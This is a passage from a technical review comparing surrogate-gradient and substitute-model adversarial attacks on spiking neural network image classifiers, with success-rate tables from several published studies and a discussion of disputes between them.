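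Flatness explains only part of the ranking. By the published formulas, the sigmoid has 79% of its peak value at a distance of 1 from the threshold, compared with 40% for the fast sigmoid and 9% for the arctangent. The sigmoid does badly on the converted VGG-16, as expected from gradient mismatch, but on the directly trained VGG-16 it does far better than the fast sigmoid, which is less flat.

The results are also specific to the settings used for each function. The Gaussian, rectangular and piecewise exponential surrogates have adjustable widths, and a different width could change their ranking. The piecewise exponential is especially hard to interpret because its published formula grows with distance from the threshold, which is probably a misprint for a function that decays.

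### Different networks, different rankings

The piecewise exponential is one of the two worst surrogates on both VGG-16 networks but comes fourth on the SEW ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 images. The directly trained VGG-16 runs for 20 timesteps and the SEW ResNet-18 for four, so errors in the VGG-16's gradient can build up over more timesteps. The two networks differ in too many other ways to establish that this is why the rankings differ.

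On ImageNet, attacks that use the piecewise exponential surrogate succeed most often. At the smallest perturbation bound, they succeed on 81.2% of images against the SEW ResNet-18 and 70.4% against a plainer spiking ResNet-18, compared with 79.7% and 67.8% for the arctangent. The rectangular surrogate has the lowest success rates on both models, at 43.8% and 35.1%. The architecture alone doesn't determine the ranking, since on CIFAR-100 the arctangent does better than the piecewise exponential against a SEW ResNet-18 at the same bound, with 70.8% against 52.8%.

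An attacker who must choose one surrogate in advance would still do well with the arctangent. At the full bound, it comes within 0.7 percentage points of the best surrogate in all eight combinations of undefended network and dataset. At smaller bounds, it is never more than 4 points behind. The changes in ranking therefore matter most to an attacker who has chosen a less reliable surrogate.

### Networks hardened against attack

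Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on SNNs that they had trained with four defences. Most of these are forms of adversarial training, which shows the network perturbed images during training so that it learns to classify them correctly:

- DM adds training images that a diffusion model has generated.
- FAT, or friendly adversarial training, stops strengthening a training example soon after it fools the network.
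- HIRE adds crafted noise to the input and updates it partway through the timesteps.
- TIC controls how much information the network carries at each timestep.

The table shows the least and most successful surrogates under Auto-PGD with 40 steps and a bound of 0.031.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, lowest | CIFAR-10, highest | CIFAR-100, lowest | CIFAR-100, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM | 34.1% (fast sigmoid) | 56.0% (rectangular) | 44.8% (fast sigmoid) | 64.3% (arctangent) |
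| FAT | 54.6% (piecewise exponential) | 73.2% (sigmoid) | 82.2% (fast sigmoid) | 90.6% (triangular and Gaussian) |
| HIRE | 31.3% (piecewise exponential) | 98.5% (STDB) | 26.2% (piecewise exponential) | 95.9% (triangular) |
| TIC | 99.7% (fast sigmoid) | 100% (all others) | 99.1% (fast sigmoid) | 100% (several) |

STDB is HIRE's own training surrogate, named after spike-timing-dependent backpropagation. Xu and colleagues added it to the usual seven for the HIRE networks only.

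Attack success varies most across surrogates for HIRE. On CIFAR-100, the attack succeeds on just over a quarter of images with the piecewise exponential surrogate and on 95.9% with the triangular one, so an evaluator who used only the piecewise exponential would think the network much more robust than it is. Attacks on the TIC networks succeed with nearly every surrogate. Evidently, even a poor surrogate can work if the network is easy enough to fool. Because these success rates are so close to 100%, the test can't show which surrogates would work best against TIC at a smaller perturbation bound.

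DM gives the most robust networks of the four, though they classify only 66.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 41.0% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly. On CIFAR-10, five of the seven surrogates reach attack success rates between 54.4% and 56.0% against DM. Among those five, the attack algorithm affects success much more than the surrogate does. With the arctangent, for example, switching from PGD to Auto-PGD raises success from 38.0% to 55.4%.

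The sigmoid surrogate is one of the weaker choices against undefended networks, but it is the best against FAT on CIFAR-10 and the second best against DM. How well a surrogate works against undefended networks therefore does not reliably predict how well it works against hardened ones.

### Varying the training surrogate as well

These experiments vary the attack surrogate but do not test the effect of the training surrogate. In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Lun and colleagues varied both. They trained the same spiking ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different surrogates and attacked each resulting network with every surrogate, using single-step FGSM with a perturbation bound of 8/255.

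The table gives success rates in percent for the five fixed surrogates. The number after "rectangular" is the half-width. The triangular surrogate has a half-width of 1, and the arctangent has a sharpness α of 2, the same function Xu and colleagues used. On the diagonal, the attacker uses the same surrogate that was used in training.

| Training surrogate | Attack: rectangular 0.5 | Attack: rectangular 1 | Attack: rectangular 2 | Attack: triangular | Attack: arctangent |
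|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular 0.5 | 29.25 | 44.50 | 50.73 | 38.41 | 65.35 |
| Rectangular 1 | 27.20 | 52.36 | 64.13 | 41.29 | 68.56 |
| Rectangular 2 | 20.99 | 48.33 | 73.03 | 37.06 | 59.41 |
| Triangular | 26.34 | 44.90 | 55.69 | 36.31 | 68.09 |
| Arctangent | 25.72 | 47.10 | 60.98 | 37.79 | 66.91 |

Changing the attack surrogate affects success far more than changing the training surrogate does. For a given network (a row), the gap between the best and worst attack is 36 points if the network was trained with the narrowest rectangle, 52 points if it was trained with the widest, and 41 or 42 points for the other three networks. When the same attack surrogate is used against different networks (a column), success varies by 5 to 9 points for four of the surrogates and by 22 points for the widest rectangle.

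Accuracy on clean images hardly depends on the training surrogate either. It ranges from 93.25% to 95.01% across the five networks, which is consistent with earlier findings that training tolerates different choices of surrogate.

The columns also suggest that vanishing gradients are the main problem for narrow attack surrogates on this network, because many useful neurons lie too far from the threshold to receive any gradient. Averaged over the five networks, the rectangular surrogate succeeds on 25.9% of images with a half-width of 0.5, 47.4% with 1 and 60.9% with 2. The arctangent averages 65.7% and the triangular surrogate 38.2%, although both have a maximum of 1. At a distance of 0.5 from the threshold, the arctangent is 0.29, lower than the triangular surrogate's 0.5. But beyond a distance of 1, the triangular surrogate is zero, while the arctangent still passes back a small gradient.

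*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* suggests a similar reason for trying wide surrogates: they give the attacker gradient information long before a neuron reaches its threshold. But a very flat surrogate can also fail, as the sigmoid's poor results against several of Xu and colleagues' undefended networks show.

On average, attacks using a given surrogate succeed about 5 percentage points more often against the network trained with that surrogate than against the other four. Most of this advantage comes from the widest rectangular surrogate, which does 15 points better against its own network. The triangular surrogate does slightly worse against its own network than against any of the others.

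The advantage of attacking with the surrogate used in training is usually too small to make it the best choice. It is the best fixed surrogate for only two of the five networks, the ones trained with the widest rectangle and with the arctangent. For the network trained with the narrowest rectangle, it is the worst of the five, with a 29.25% success rate compared with 65.35% for the arctangent. Lun and colleagues propose an adaptive surrogate that beats every fixed one on all five networks.

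### One step and many steps

The grid's main limitation is that it comes from a one-step attack. On the network trained with the rectangular surrogate of half-width 1, attacks using that same surrogate succeed on 52.36% of images with one-step FGSM, 99.81% with PGD and 99.67% with Auto-PGD. In the one-step test, the arctangent surrogate's success rate is 16 points higher than the training surrogate's, but with PGD no other surrogate could improve on the training surrogate by more than 0.19 points.

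Even at a bound of 2/255, PGD succeeds on 66.74% of images, more than FGSM does at 8/255. Every adversarial example PGD finds at the smaller bound is also within the larger one, so FGSM's success rate can badly understate how many adversarial examples exist. It measures how well one gradient predicts the effect of a large step. PGD recalculates the gradient at each step as the membrane potentials change, so neurons that start outside a narrow surrogate's range can come within it later.

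One-step tests can also exaggerate the differences between networks. Lun and colleagues trained the same architecture with different leak factors and attacked each network using the surrogate gradient used to train it. As the leak factor λ rose from 0.25 to 1 (no leak), the success rate of FGSM, a one-step attack, fell from 63.79% to 40.57%. The success rate of PGD, a multi-step attack, fell only from 99.89% to 95.39%.

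More steps do not always make up for a poor surrogate. Lun and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at 8/255. With the training surrogate, FGSM succeeded on 22.31% of images, PGD on 28.23% and Auto-PGD on 41.39%, but Auto-PGD with their adaptive surrogate reached 71.92%. The fast sigmoid's 17.4% in Xu and colleagues' comparison also came from a multi-step attack, on a network with no defence. The grid is good evidence about the quality of a single gradient, but it can't show how large the gaps between surrogates would be in a stronger attack.

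### What knowing the training surrogate is worth

The grid makes it possible to compare attackers who know different things. Averaged over the five networks, their success rates would be:

| Attacker's choice of surrogate | Average FGSM success |
|---|---|
| Narrowest rectangle every time | 25.9% |
| Each network's training surrogate | 51.6% |
| Arctangent every time | 65.7% |
| Best of the five for each network | 68.4% |

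An attacker who discovers the training surrogate and uses it does 14 points worse than one who knows nothing about the training and always uses the arctangent. Knowing the training surrogate could still help someone who had seen the whole grid, because they could look up the best attack for each network. They would gain an average of 2.7 points over the arctangent, all of it from the network trained with the widest rectangle, where the gain is 13.6 points. An attacker who chooses the narrowest rectangle does about 40 points worse than one who chooses the arctangent. Since there is only one trained network per surrogate, small differences such as the 2.7 points may reflect chance in training.

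HIRE's own surrogate provides a test with multi-step attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16, STDB is the best choice, with 98.5% attack success under Auto-PGD. The fast sigmoid comes next with 93.6%, although it is the worst surrogate on the undefended VGG-16. Under ordinary PGD, a weaker attack here, STDB leads by more, 96.4% to 84.9%.

On CIFAR-100, where the network is the smaller VGG-11, Auto-PGD has a success rate of only 68.0% with STDB, the training surrogate, compared with 94.9% to 95.9% with the triangular, Gaussian, arctangent and rectangular surrogates. An attacker who used only the training surrogate would miss more than a quarter of the images that the triangular surrogate can turn into adversarial examples. With STDB, PGD does slightly better than Auto-PGD, at 69.1%.

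Results on the undefended networks suggest the same, though less directly. Xu and colleagues took their directly trained VGG-16 from the paper that proposed the Gaussian surrogate and followed that paper's training settings, so they probably trained it with the Gaussian. Attacks using the Gaussian succeed on 90.6% of CIFAR-10 images at the full bound, 4 points less than attacks using the arctangent. At a bound of 0.0124, the difference is 7 points.

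Özdenizci and Legenstein also tested networks hardened with SNN-RAT, which combines one-step adversarial training with a constraint on the weights. A seven-step PGD attack with the training surrogate reduced accuracy to 21.16% on CIFAR-10 and 11.31% on CIFAR-100. When they attacked each image with a range of backward functions and counted a success if any of them fooled the network, accuracy fell to 13.47% and 7.76%. As a share of the images classified correctly before the attack, successful attacks rose from about 77% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from about 84% to 89% on CIFAR-100.

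Their ensemble contained 19 backward functions: five triangular, five rectangular, six exponential and three other approximations. One of the triangular functions was the training surrogate, which gave the ensemble a built-in advantage. Some of the improvement may also come from having 19 attempts per image, since each PGD run starts from a random point. Even so, the result shows that a network can look more robust than it is when the evaluation uses only the training surrogate, which Özdenizci and Legenstein describe as the practice in earlier studies.

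An attacker who has the weights can run an ensemble like this one, so learning which surrogate was used in training only adds one more candidate. That candidate helped most against the HIRE network on CIFAR-10, where leaving it out would have lowered Auto-PGD's success rate by at most 4.9 points. Using only the piecewise exponential would have lowered it by 67 points.

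## Attacks that build a better backward function

Every surrogate compared so far applies one fixed formula to all neurons, timesteps and images. Since 2022, researchers have designed backward functions that also use information a white-box attacker can observe while the network runs, such as firing rates or how far each neuron's potential is from the threshold. These methods do not need the surrogate used in training.

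### Gradients through firing rates

A spike is all or nothing, but a neuron's firing rate over several timesteps can take intermediate values, so an attacker can try to differentiate rates instead of spikes. *SNN-RAT* (Ding, Bu and colleagues, 2022) did this with Backward Pass Through Rate (BPTR), which calculates how the loss changes with each neuron's average firing rate. BPTR assumes that the order of the spikes hardly matters.

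The assumption suits neurons without leak better than leaky ones. Hao, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks through Combining Rate and Temporal Information*, attacked directly trained VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10 using FGSM at 8/255. When the neurons had no leak, BPTR succeeded on 88.8% of images and the training surrogate on 86.3%. With a leak factor of 0.5, BPTR dropped to 82.7% while the training surrogate reached 91.7%. A leaky neuron gives recent spikes more weight than old ones, and an average over all timesteps ignores this weighting.

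Bu, Ding and colleagues introduced the Rate Gradient Approximation attack (RGA) in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023). They first tested whether spike order matters by randomly shuffling each neuron's output spikes in time, which keeps the firing rate the same. Accuracy fell only from 93.06% to 92.21% on a VGG-11 without a leak, and from 91.48% to 91.23% on one with a leak factor of 0.5. This shows that the networks can classify ordinary images almost as well without spike timing. It is weaker evidence about adversarial examples, which lie near a decision boundary, where moving a single spike might change the predicted class.

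RGA takes each neuron's average input current, I, and needs the slope of the firing rate r with respect to I. For a leaky neuron that receives a constant current, Bu and colleagues derive

r = 1 / ⌈log_λ((I − θ(1 − λ)) / I)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of timesteps. With λ = 0.5, θ = 1 and I = 0.7, the logarithm is 1.81, which rounds up to 2. The neuron fires at every second timestep, as in the first table of this report. It never fires if I is 0.5 or less.

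The slope of this curve is zero over long stretches and grows without limit near the point where the neuron starts to fire, so RGA replaces the curve with two straight lines. At the published settings, and with λ = 0.5 and θ = 1, the replacement's slope is 0.2 for currents up to 0.5 and 0.6 for currents from 0.5 to 2. The slope is zero outside these ranges.

These lines are crude approximations. In the worked example with two neurons, the currents are 0.95 and 0.6, so both neurons get a slope of 0.6. The neuron with the larger weight then dominates, and the attacker moves the input the wrong way, as with the widest rectangular surrogate. The example uses one timestep, which is the hardest case for a method based on rates, but even over four timesteps a neuron can have only five firing rates.

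In Bu and colleagues' own tests, RGA raised FGSM's success rate from 86.3% to 93.7% on the VGG-11 without a leak. Their PGD attacks took only five steps, but at 8/255 both RGA and the training surrogate succeeded on more than 99% of images on most of the undefended networks, so these results barely distinguish the two methods. For Poisson encoding, RGA passes the gradient straight through the random encoder, because the expected number of spikes per timestep equals the pixel's brightness. Doubling the number of attack timesteps gives a steadier estimate of the firing rates, and raised FGSM's success rate on a Poisson-encoded network from 58.0% to 60.5%.

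RGA's worst published result is on a spiking transformer that classifies 84.28% of ImageNet images correctly. In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Lun and colleagues attacked it with PGD at 8/255. RGA succeeded on 2.84% of images, the training surrogate on 99.89% and their own method on 100%. RGA did better with one step (4.97%) than with many, which suggests that its gradient was uninformative. Lun and colleagues don't explain why, but a transformer's currents may often fall where RGA's lines have a slope of zero. Bu and colleagues checked those lines against the currents and rates in a VGG-11.

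### Adding timing back

How often a neuron fires depends on the order of its input currents as well as their average. A neuron with a threshold of 1, no leak and a soft reset fires three times if its inputs arrive in the order 2, 2, −1, −1, but only once if they arrive as −1, −1, 2, 2. Hao and colleagues give similar examples, and their Hybrid Adversarial attack based on Rate and Temporal information (HART) therefore uses the membrane potential at every timestep as well as the average current.

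HART leaves the forward pass alone and changes the chain rule in two ways. It drops the term that carries the error from one timestep back to the previous one, and it averages what remains over all T timesteps. In the notation used earlier, the gradient for layer l becomes

δₗ = [(1/T) · Σₜ g(uₗ[t] − θ)] · (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁)

This has the same form as a backward pass through an ANN, except that the surrogate's average value replaces the activation's derivative. The attacker can sum the surrogate values during the forward pass and then run one backward pass instead of one per timestep.

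The surrogate g is triangular, and its half-width controls how much timing matters. For the neuron in the first table, with potentials of 0.70, 1.05, 0.70 and 1.05, a half-width of 1 gives surrogate values of 0.7, 0.95, 0.7 and 0.95, so every timestep counts about equally. A half-width of 0.1 gives 0, 5, 0 and 5, so only the timesteps where the potential is close to the threshold count. Hao and colleagues recommend trying several evenly spaced half-widths, because attack success tends to rise to a single peak and then fall as the half-width increases. The best half-width was smaller for leaky neurons than for neurons without a leak.

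HART's gradient provably equals a rate-based gradient on average, but only under strong conditions. The neurons must have a soft reset, their average potential must be proportional to their average input, and the surrogate values must add up to a particular total. The proof does not show that either gradient points towards an adversarial example.

The most informative test in the paper uses a VGG-11 hardened against attack, with a leak factor of 0.9. Under PGD at 8/255, HART succeeded on 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 78.6% for the training surrogate, 74.4% for RGA and 61.5% for BPTR. RGA and BPTR, the two purely rate-based methods, did worse than the training surrogate, although RGA had beaten it on the undefended version under FGSM.

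HART is less reliable on neurons without a leak. On an undefended VGG-11 at the small bound of 2/255, PGD with HART beat PGD with the training surrogate by 78.3% to 66.3% when the leak factor was 0.5. Without a leak, HART did slightly worse than the training surrogate, at 65.3% against 65.6%. Wang and colleagues found a much larger gap on a hardened network without a leak, where HART reached 65.2% and the training surrogate 76.5%. HART drops a term that shrinks by the leak factor at each timestep, so it discards more of the gradient when there is no leak. The width may also have contributed, since Hao and colleagues advise a larger width for neurons without a leak.

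### Choosing a surrogate at every step

Xu and colleagues' Mixed Dynamic Spiking Estimation attack (MDSE) keeps the standard surrogates but can switch between them at each step. The attacker calculates a gradient with each surrogate, makes a trial move along each gradient, and runs the altered images through the real network. The attacker then uses the gradient whose trial image has the highest loss.

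In the worked example, MDSE could choose among the three rectangular surrogates. The narrowest leaves x at 0.5, the widest lowers it to 0.4, and the middle one raises it to 0.6. Only the middle one changes the real margin, so MDSE picks it. But if each step were only 0.02, the trial points would be 0.5, 0.48 and 0.52, no neuron would fire at any of them, and the three surrogates would tie. Ties should be rarer in a large network, which has many more neurons near their thresholds, but the choice still depends on the loss changing within one step. MDSE also needs one backward and one forward pass per surrogate, and it applies the same surrogate to every neuron.

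MDSE was designed to fool several networks at once, so it also blends their gradients, with weights that it updates during the attack. Xu and colleagues measured it on pairs of networks and counted a success only if an image fooled both. To isolate the effect of the menu, they ran the same attack with one surrogate, the arctangent, and with several:

| Hardened pair | CIFAR-10, one surrogate | CIFAR-10, several | CIFAR-100, one surrogate | CIFAR-100, several |
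|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAT and HIRE | 22.6% | 47.1% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| DM and HIRE | 21.4% | 38.5% | 38.0% | 39.0% |
| TIC and HIRE | 66.4% | 68.5% | 72.9% | 79.3% |
| DM and FAT | 23.2% | 29.7% | 37.4% | 41.0% |
| FAT and TIC | 23.8% | 27.1% | 46.6% | 47.7% |
| DM and TIC | 22.2% | 25.4% | 35.8% | 38.5% |

The two largest gains involve the HIRE network on CIFAR-10, where the arctangent is a poor choice. In Xu and colleagues' separate PGD tests on that network, the arctangent succeeded on 66.7% of images, about 30 points less than HIRE's own training surrogate, STDB. On the CIFAR-100 version, where the arctangent already succeeded on 95.0% of images, the same two pairs gained only 4.4 and 1.0 points. Switching surrogates seems to help most when the default suits the network poorly. Some of the gain may also come from selection, because Xu and colleagues tried several sets of surrogates,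 with STDB among the options, and reported the best result. The tests do not show how much switching would add against a single SNN.

### Matching the width to the network

Lun and colleagues use the network's own membrane potentials to set the width of a single Gaussian surrogate. They call it the potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG), and they derive it from a standard way of estimating a slope without differentiating. The attacker checks the function at two points on either side of u and divides the difference in output by the distance between them:

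z · (s(u + cz) − s(u − cz)) / (2c)

Here s is the spike function, z is a random number and c sets the scale of the probe. The two outputs differ only if the threshold lies between the two points, which requires c|z| to exceed the neuron's distance d from the threshold. The estimate is |z|/(2c) if they differ and zero otherwise.

The next step is to average over z. If z follows a standard normal distribution with density φ, positive and negative values contribute equally, and the average is

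(1/c) · ∫ z · φ(z) dz, taken from d/c to infinity

The integral equals φ(d/c), because the derivative of φ(z) is −z · φ(z). Setting c to σ, the standard deviation of the membrane potentials, gives

g(u) = 1/(√(2π) · σ) · exp(−(u − θ)² / (2σ²))

This is the Gaussian surrogate from the earlier table with sharpness α = 1/σ, so it gets flatter as the potentials spread out. If the two neurons in the worked example form one group, σ is 0.175 and α is about 5.7, which makes the surrogate sharp enough to give the attacker the right direction.

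In choosing c = σ, Lun and colleagues assume that the potentials follow a normal distribution and that an attack leaves this distribution roughly unchanged. They justify the second assumption by noting that a large change in firing rate would show up in the chip's power consumption. This gives an attacker a reason to keep firing rates stable, but it does not show that an attack does so. The potential u must also be close to the mean of the distribution for z to average zero.

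That last condition fails for neurons about to fire, where it matters most. Neurons fire at far fewer than half of all timesteps, so the mean potential lies below the threshold, and a neuron about to fire is far from that mean. More potentials lie just below the threshold than just above it. An unshifted Gaussian therefore gives most of the total gradient to neurons below the threshold, so the attack mainly makes neurons fire and does little to silence those it could.

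Lun and colleagues correct for this by moving the peak half a standard deviation above the threshold:

g(u) = 1/(√(2π) · σ) · exp(−(u − θ − 0.5σ)² / (2σ²))

Before the shift, neurons one standard deviation above and below the threshold both receive 61% of the peak gradient. Afterwards, the one above receives 88% and the one below 32%. The higher weight on neurons above the threshold compensates for their smaller number. The shift's value of 0.5 comes from experiment rather than from the derivation. FGSM's success rose as the shift grew from zero and fell again when it became too large.

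PDSG, the adaptive surrogate in Lun and colleagues' grid of training and attack surrogates, succeeded on 79.6% to 84.7% of images, at least 11 points more than the best fixed surrogate on each network. PDSG was also less sensitive to the leak factor. As this factor rose from 0.25 to 1, FGSM's success rate fell by 5 points with PDSG and by 23 points with the training surrogate.

Against networks that classify still images, PDSG beat the training surrogate at 8/255 in all 12 comparisons, which cover six networks, each attacked with FGSM and PGD. At 2/255 it did better in eight of 12 and worse in the other four, which all used PGD. One of those four was on the ImageNet transformer, where PDSG reached 87.4% and the training surrogate 90.0%.

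PDSG can also miss most adversarial examples. On a ResNet-18 hardened at 2/255 and attacked at the same bound, PGD with PDSG succeeded on 10.7% of images, while Square Attack, which uses the network's output scores instead of gradients, succeeded on 44.8%. Lun and colleagues attribute PDSG's poor result to the network's training against PGD at that same bound. At 8/255, PDSG did better than Square Attack, 62.2% to 56.5%.

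### A separate sharpness for every neuron

PDSG gives the same width to every neuron in a channel, a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image, and takes its statistics from a batch of images. Wang and colleagues criticise this because neurons behave differently on different images. Their Adaptive Sharpness Surrogate Gradient (ASSG) tracks each neuron separately, for each image and timestep, throughout the attack.

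The method applies their limit on gradient vanishing, in which a surrogate's sharpness should be ω, the constant written earlier as G⁻¹(A), divided by the neuron's average distance from the threshold. ASSG estimates that average as it goes. If dᵏ is a neuron's distance at iteration k, the update at the published settings for direct encoding is

Mᵏ = 0.9 · Mᵏ⁻¹ + 0.1 · dᵏ

Dᵏ = 0.9 · Dᵏ⁻¹ + 0.1 · |dᵏ − Mᵏ|

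αᵏ = ω / (Mᵏ + 1.5 · Dᵏ)

M is a running average of the distance, and D is a running average of how much the distance varies. M starts at 1 and D at 0. A neuron that stays close to its threshold gets a sharp surrogate, while one whose distance is large or varies a lot gets a flat surrogate.

Suppose the two neurons in the worked example stay at distances of 0.05 and 0.4, and the surrogate is an arctangent with ω = 3.07. After one iteration, both have a sharpness of about 3. After 50 iterations, the first neuron's sharpness is 34 and the second's is 7. This slow start may be why, in Wang and colleagues' plots, the loss under ASSG is at first lower than the loss under HART or the training surrogate, and only later exceeds both.

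If a neuron's distance d stays constant for long enough, α · d settles at ω, and the surrogate's value becomes a constant divided by d. In the worked example, each neuron's contribution to the gradient is then proportional to its weight divided by its distance, which is 1/0.05 = 20 for the first neuron and 3/0.4 = 7.5 for the second. These are the inverses of how far x has to move to make each neuron fire (0.05 and 0.133). ASSG therefore gives more influence to the neuron that the attacker can flip more easily, which is the information that the widest fixed surrogate lost. The relationship is only approximate in a deep network, because many pixels affect each neuron and potentials change during the attack.

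The constant depends on the surrogate's shape but not on the neuron, so shape should matter less under ASSG. Wang and colleagues' results fit this. They attacked a hardened CIFAR-10 network using five shapes, and for the fixed surrogates they searched for the best single sharpness for each shape. Attack success across the shapes ranged from 77.9% to 84.0% with fixed surrogates and from 86.8% to 89.5% with ASSG.

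ASSG assumes that a neuron's past distances predict its present one, and the term D allows for neurons where they don't. Attack success on the same network was 86.3% without D, 88.4% with D at its standard coefficient of 1.5, and 89.3% at 3.5. Wang and colleagues searched again for the best ω at each coefficient, so the gain probably comes from flattening the surrogates of erratic neurons rather than all surrogates. They leave the reason for future work. Success was still rising at the largest coefficient they tried, so the standard coefficient is probably not the best one.

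They pair ASSG with a new search method, Stable Adaptive Projected Gradient Descent (SA-PGD). PGD moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full step, even if the gradient's sign keeps changing. SA-PGD keeps a running total m of past gradients and another, v, of past squared gradients. It moves each pixel by

clip(η · m / (√v + ξ), −η, η)

where η is the step size, which follows Auto-PGD's schedule, and ξ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign builds up little m but a normal amount of v, so it moves less. The clip keeps any pixel from moving more than η at once. Wang and colleagues also tried a similar method without the clip. It beat Auto-PGD in short attacks but fell behind in long ones.

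### Which part produces the gain

Wang and colleagues tested all these backward functions except MDSE on hardened networks, using 100-iteration attacks at 8/255. The table gives success rates for one CIFAR-10 network, a 19-layer SEW ResNet hardened with standard adversarial training. The last column gives the time for 100 steps of SA-PGD on a batch of 256 images.

| Backward function | Auto-PGD | SA-PGD | Seconds |
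|---|---|---|---|
| RGA | 63.94% | 65.08% | 8.0 |
| BPTR | 66.45% | 66.85% | 7.7 |
| PDSG | 69.31% | 68.76% | 13.7 |
| Training surrogate | 75.38% | 75.11% | 11.3 |
| HART | 77.22% | 79.49% | 11.2 |
| ASSG | 84.06% | 88.44% | 15.4 |

With SA-PGD, ASSG beats the training surrogate, a triangular function, by 13.3 points. Most of that gain, 8.9 points, comes from replacing the triangular function with a fixed arctangent of well-chosen sharpness, which reaches 84.04%. Adapting the surrogate to individual neurons adds the other 4.4 points. On CIFAR-100, the training surrogate reaches 88.26%, the tuned arctangent 91.40% and ASSG 93.19%.

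The fixed arctangent also beats HART, PDSG, RGA and BPTR on both datasets. This comparison favours the arctangent, because Wang and colleagues searched for its best sharpness but ran RGA and PDSG with the settings from the original papers. They also tuned ASSG, choosing the best of nine values of A for each network. A white-box attacker can do the same, but must repeat the attack to do so. Even so, an evaluator with limited time might gain more from tuning a simple surrogate than from running a complicated one untuned.

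SA-PGD improves on Auto-PGD only when the gradient is good enough. It raises attack success by 4.4 percentage points with ASSG and 2.3 with HART, but not at all with the training surrogate or PDSG. In Wang and colleagues' tests, success with ASSG was still rising slightly after 1,000 iterations with every search method, so even 88.44% understates how many images have adversarial examples.

ASSG's lead over HART also holds in deeper networks. On CIFAR-10 under SA-PGD, the lead is 9.0 points with 19 layers, 9.5 with 31 and 14.0 with 43. On CIFAR-100 it is about 2 points at every depth. ASSG needs only the distance to the threshold, not an equation for how potentials build up. This helps on unusual neurons, including the parallel spiking neuron, where HART does much worse than the training surrogate.

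The exception is Poisson encoding, where HART beats ASSG by 63.6% to 62.8% on CIFAR-10 and by 81.15% to 81.01% on CIFAR-100, using 50 iterations of SA-PGD with ten random encodings averaged at each iteration. The differences are small, but Lun and colleagues' results also favour HART. Under PGD at 8/255, it succeeded on 42.3% of images, compared with 40.0% for PDSG and 39.7% for the training surrogate. HART's averaging over timesteps may smooth out some of the encoder's randomness, while ASSG has to estimate distances that change with every random encoding of the same image.

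### The dispute over PDSG

Lun and colleagues found that PDSG generally outperformed the training surrogate, but Wang and colleagues found the opposite. Under Auto-PGD, PDSG did worse than the training surrogate on all eight of their hardened CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, by 3.4 to 7.1 points. RGA also did worse than the training surrogate, contrary to the results of Bu and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences reported in the papers on RGA, HART and PDSG to short attacks. They write that these papers compared methods only under PGD with 10 iterations, so a method could have done best by raising the loss quickly at the start. The explanation is plausible for undefended networks at a perturbation limit of 8/255, where most of the gaps between methods under FGSM disappear under PGD.

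It does not fully explain the reversal, because PDSG also led under Auto-PGD in Lun and colleagues' tests. PDSG's 30-point lead over the training surrogate on their hardened ResNet-18 at 8/255 is much larger than its deficit on any of Wang and colleagues' networks. On that ResNet-18, HART came within about a point of PDSG, while RGA trailed PDSG by 15 points but still beat the training surrogate.

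Lun and colleagues trained their hardened network against perturbations of 2/255, and it classifies 90.65% of clean images correctly. Wang and colleagues trained the hardened network in the table above against 8/255, and it classifies 78.69% correctly. The two groups also used different architectures and training surrogates. The neuron model is a less likely cause. Wang and colleagues normally scale a neuron's input by 1 − λ, which Lun and colleagues do not. When they removed the scaling, PDSG still trailed by 71.9% to 65.8%.

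Lun and colleagues' results partly support Wang and colleagues. At 2/255, the training surrogate beat PDSG under Auto-PGD on two undefended networks, by 47.0% to 45.6% on a CIFAR-10 VGG-11 and by 85.1% to 83.2% on a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18. PDSG may therefore lose its advantage when the permitted change is small relative to what the network can withstand. But PDSG still led by 21.6% to 14.3% on the hardened ResNet-18 at 2/255, the hardest of these cases.

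A more direct test would run Lun and colleagues' attack code on Wang and colleagues' networks, and vice versa, with the same number of iterations and the same amount of tuning. Both groups have released their code. Until someone runs that test, an evaluator can try both surrogates on each image.

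## Substitute models trained by querying a spiking network

An attacker who can feed images to a spiking network but cannot read its weights can still train a substitute model to imitate it, and then make adversarial examples on the substitute. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to do this when the target returns only a label, with no confidence scores. The attacker trains the substitute in five steps:

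1. Collect a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task.
3. Query the target for the label of every input in the set.
4. Train the substitute on those labels.
5. Make a new input from each existing one, add the new inputs to the set, and return to step 3.

The fifth step uses the substitute's own gradient:

x′ = x + η · sign(∇ₓF_y(x))

Here y is the label that the target gave x, F_y is the substitute's output for that label, and η is the step size. The new inputs lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so their labels help locate the target's decision boundaries. When Papernot and colleagues queried random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn. The training set doubles each round, so 100 inputs become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker then runs FGSM or a similar attack on the finished substitute.

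Papernot and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. Starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, they trained a substitute that classified only 67.00% of test digits correctly. The target still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with the substitute, but the perturbation bound was 0.3, nearly ten times the common 8/255.

The target does not need a gradient. The attack also works on decision trees, whose output jumps from one class to another as an SNN's does, but substitutes copied them less well. After nine rounds, an ANN substitute gave the same label as the tree on 62.75% of test images, compared with 78% to 82% for four other kinds of classifier. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the jumps may be the reason. If so, SNNs would also be harder to copy.

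Attacking through a substitute can work better than attacking the target directly if the target's gradients are uninformative. Against an ANN hardened with perturbations of 0.15, FGSM with perturbations of 0.4 succeeded 43.29% of the time using the target's own gradient and 71.25% using examples from a substitute.

When the substitute is an ANN, the attacker never backpropagates through the SNN, so not knowing which surrogate gradient the SNN was trained with can't explain a low success rate.

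### ANN and SNN targets compared

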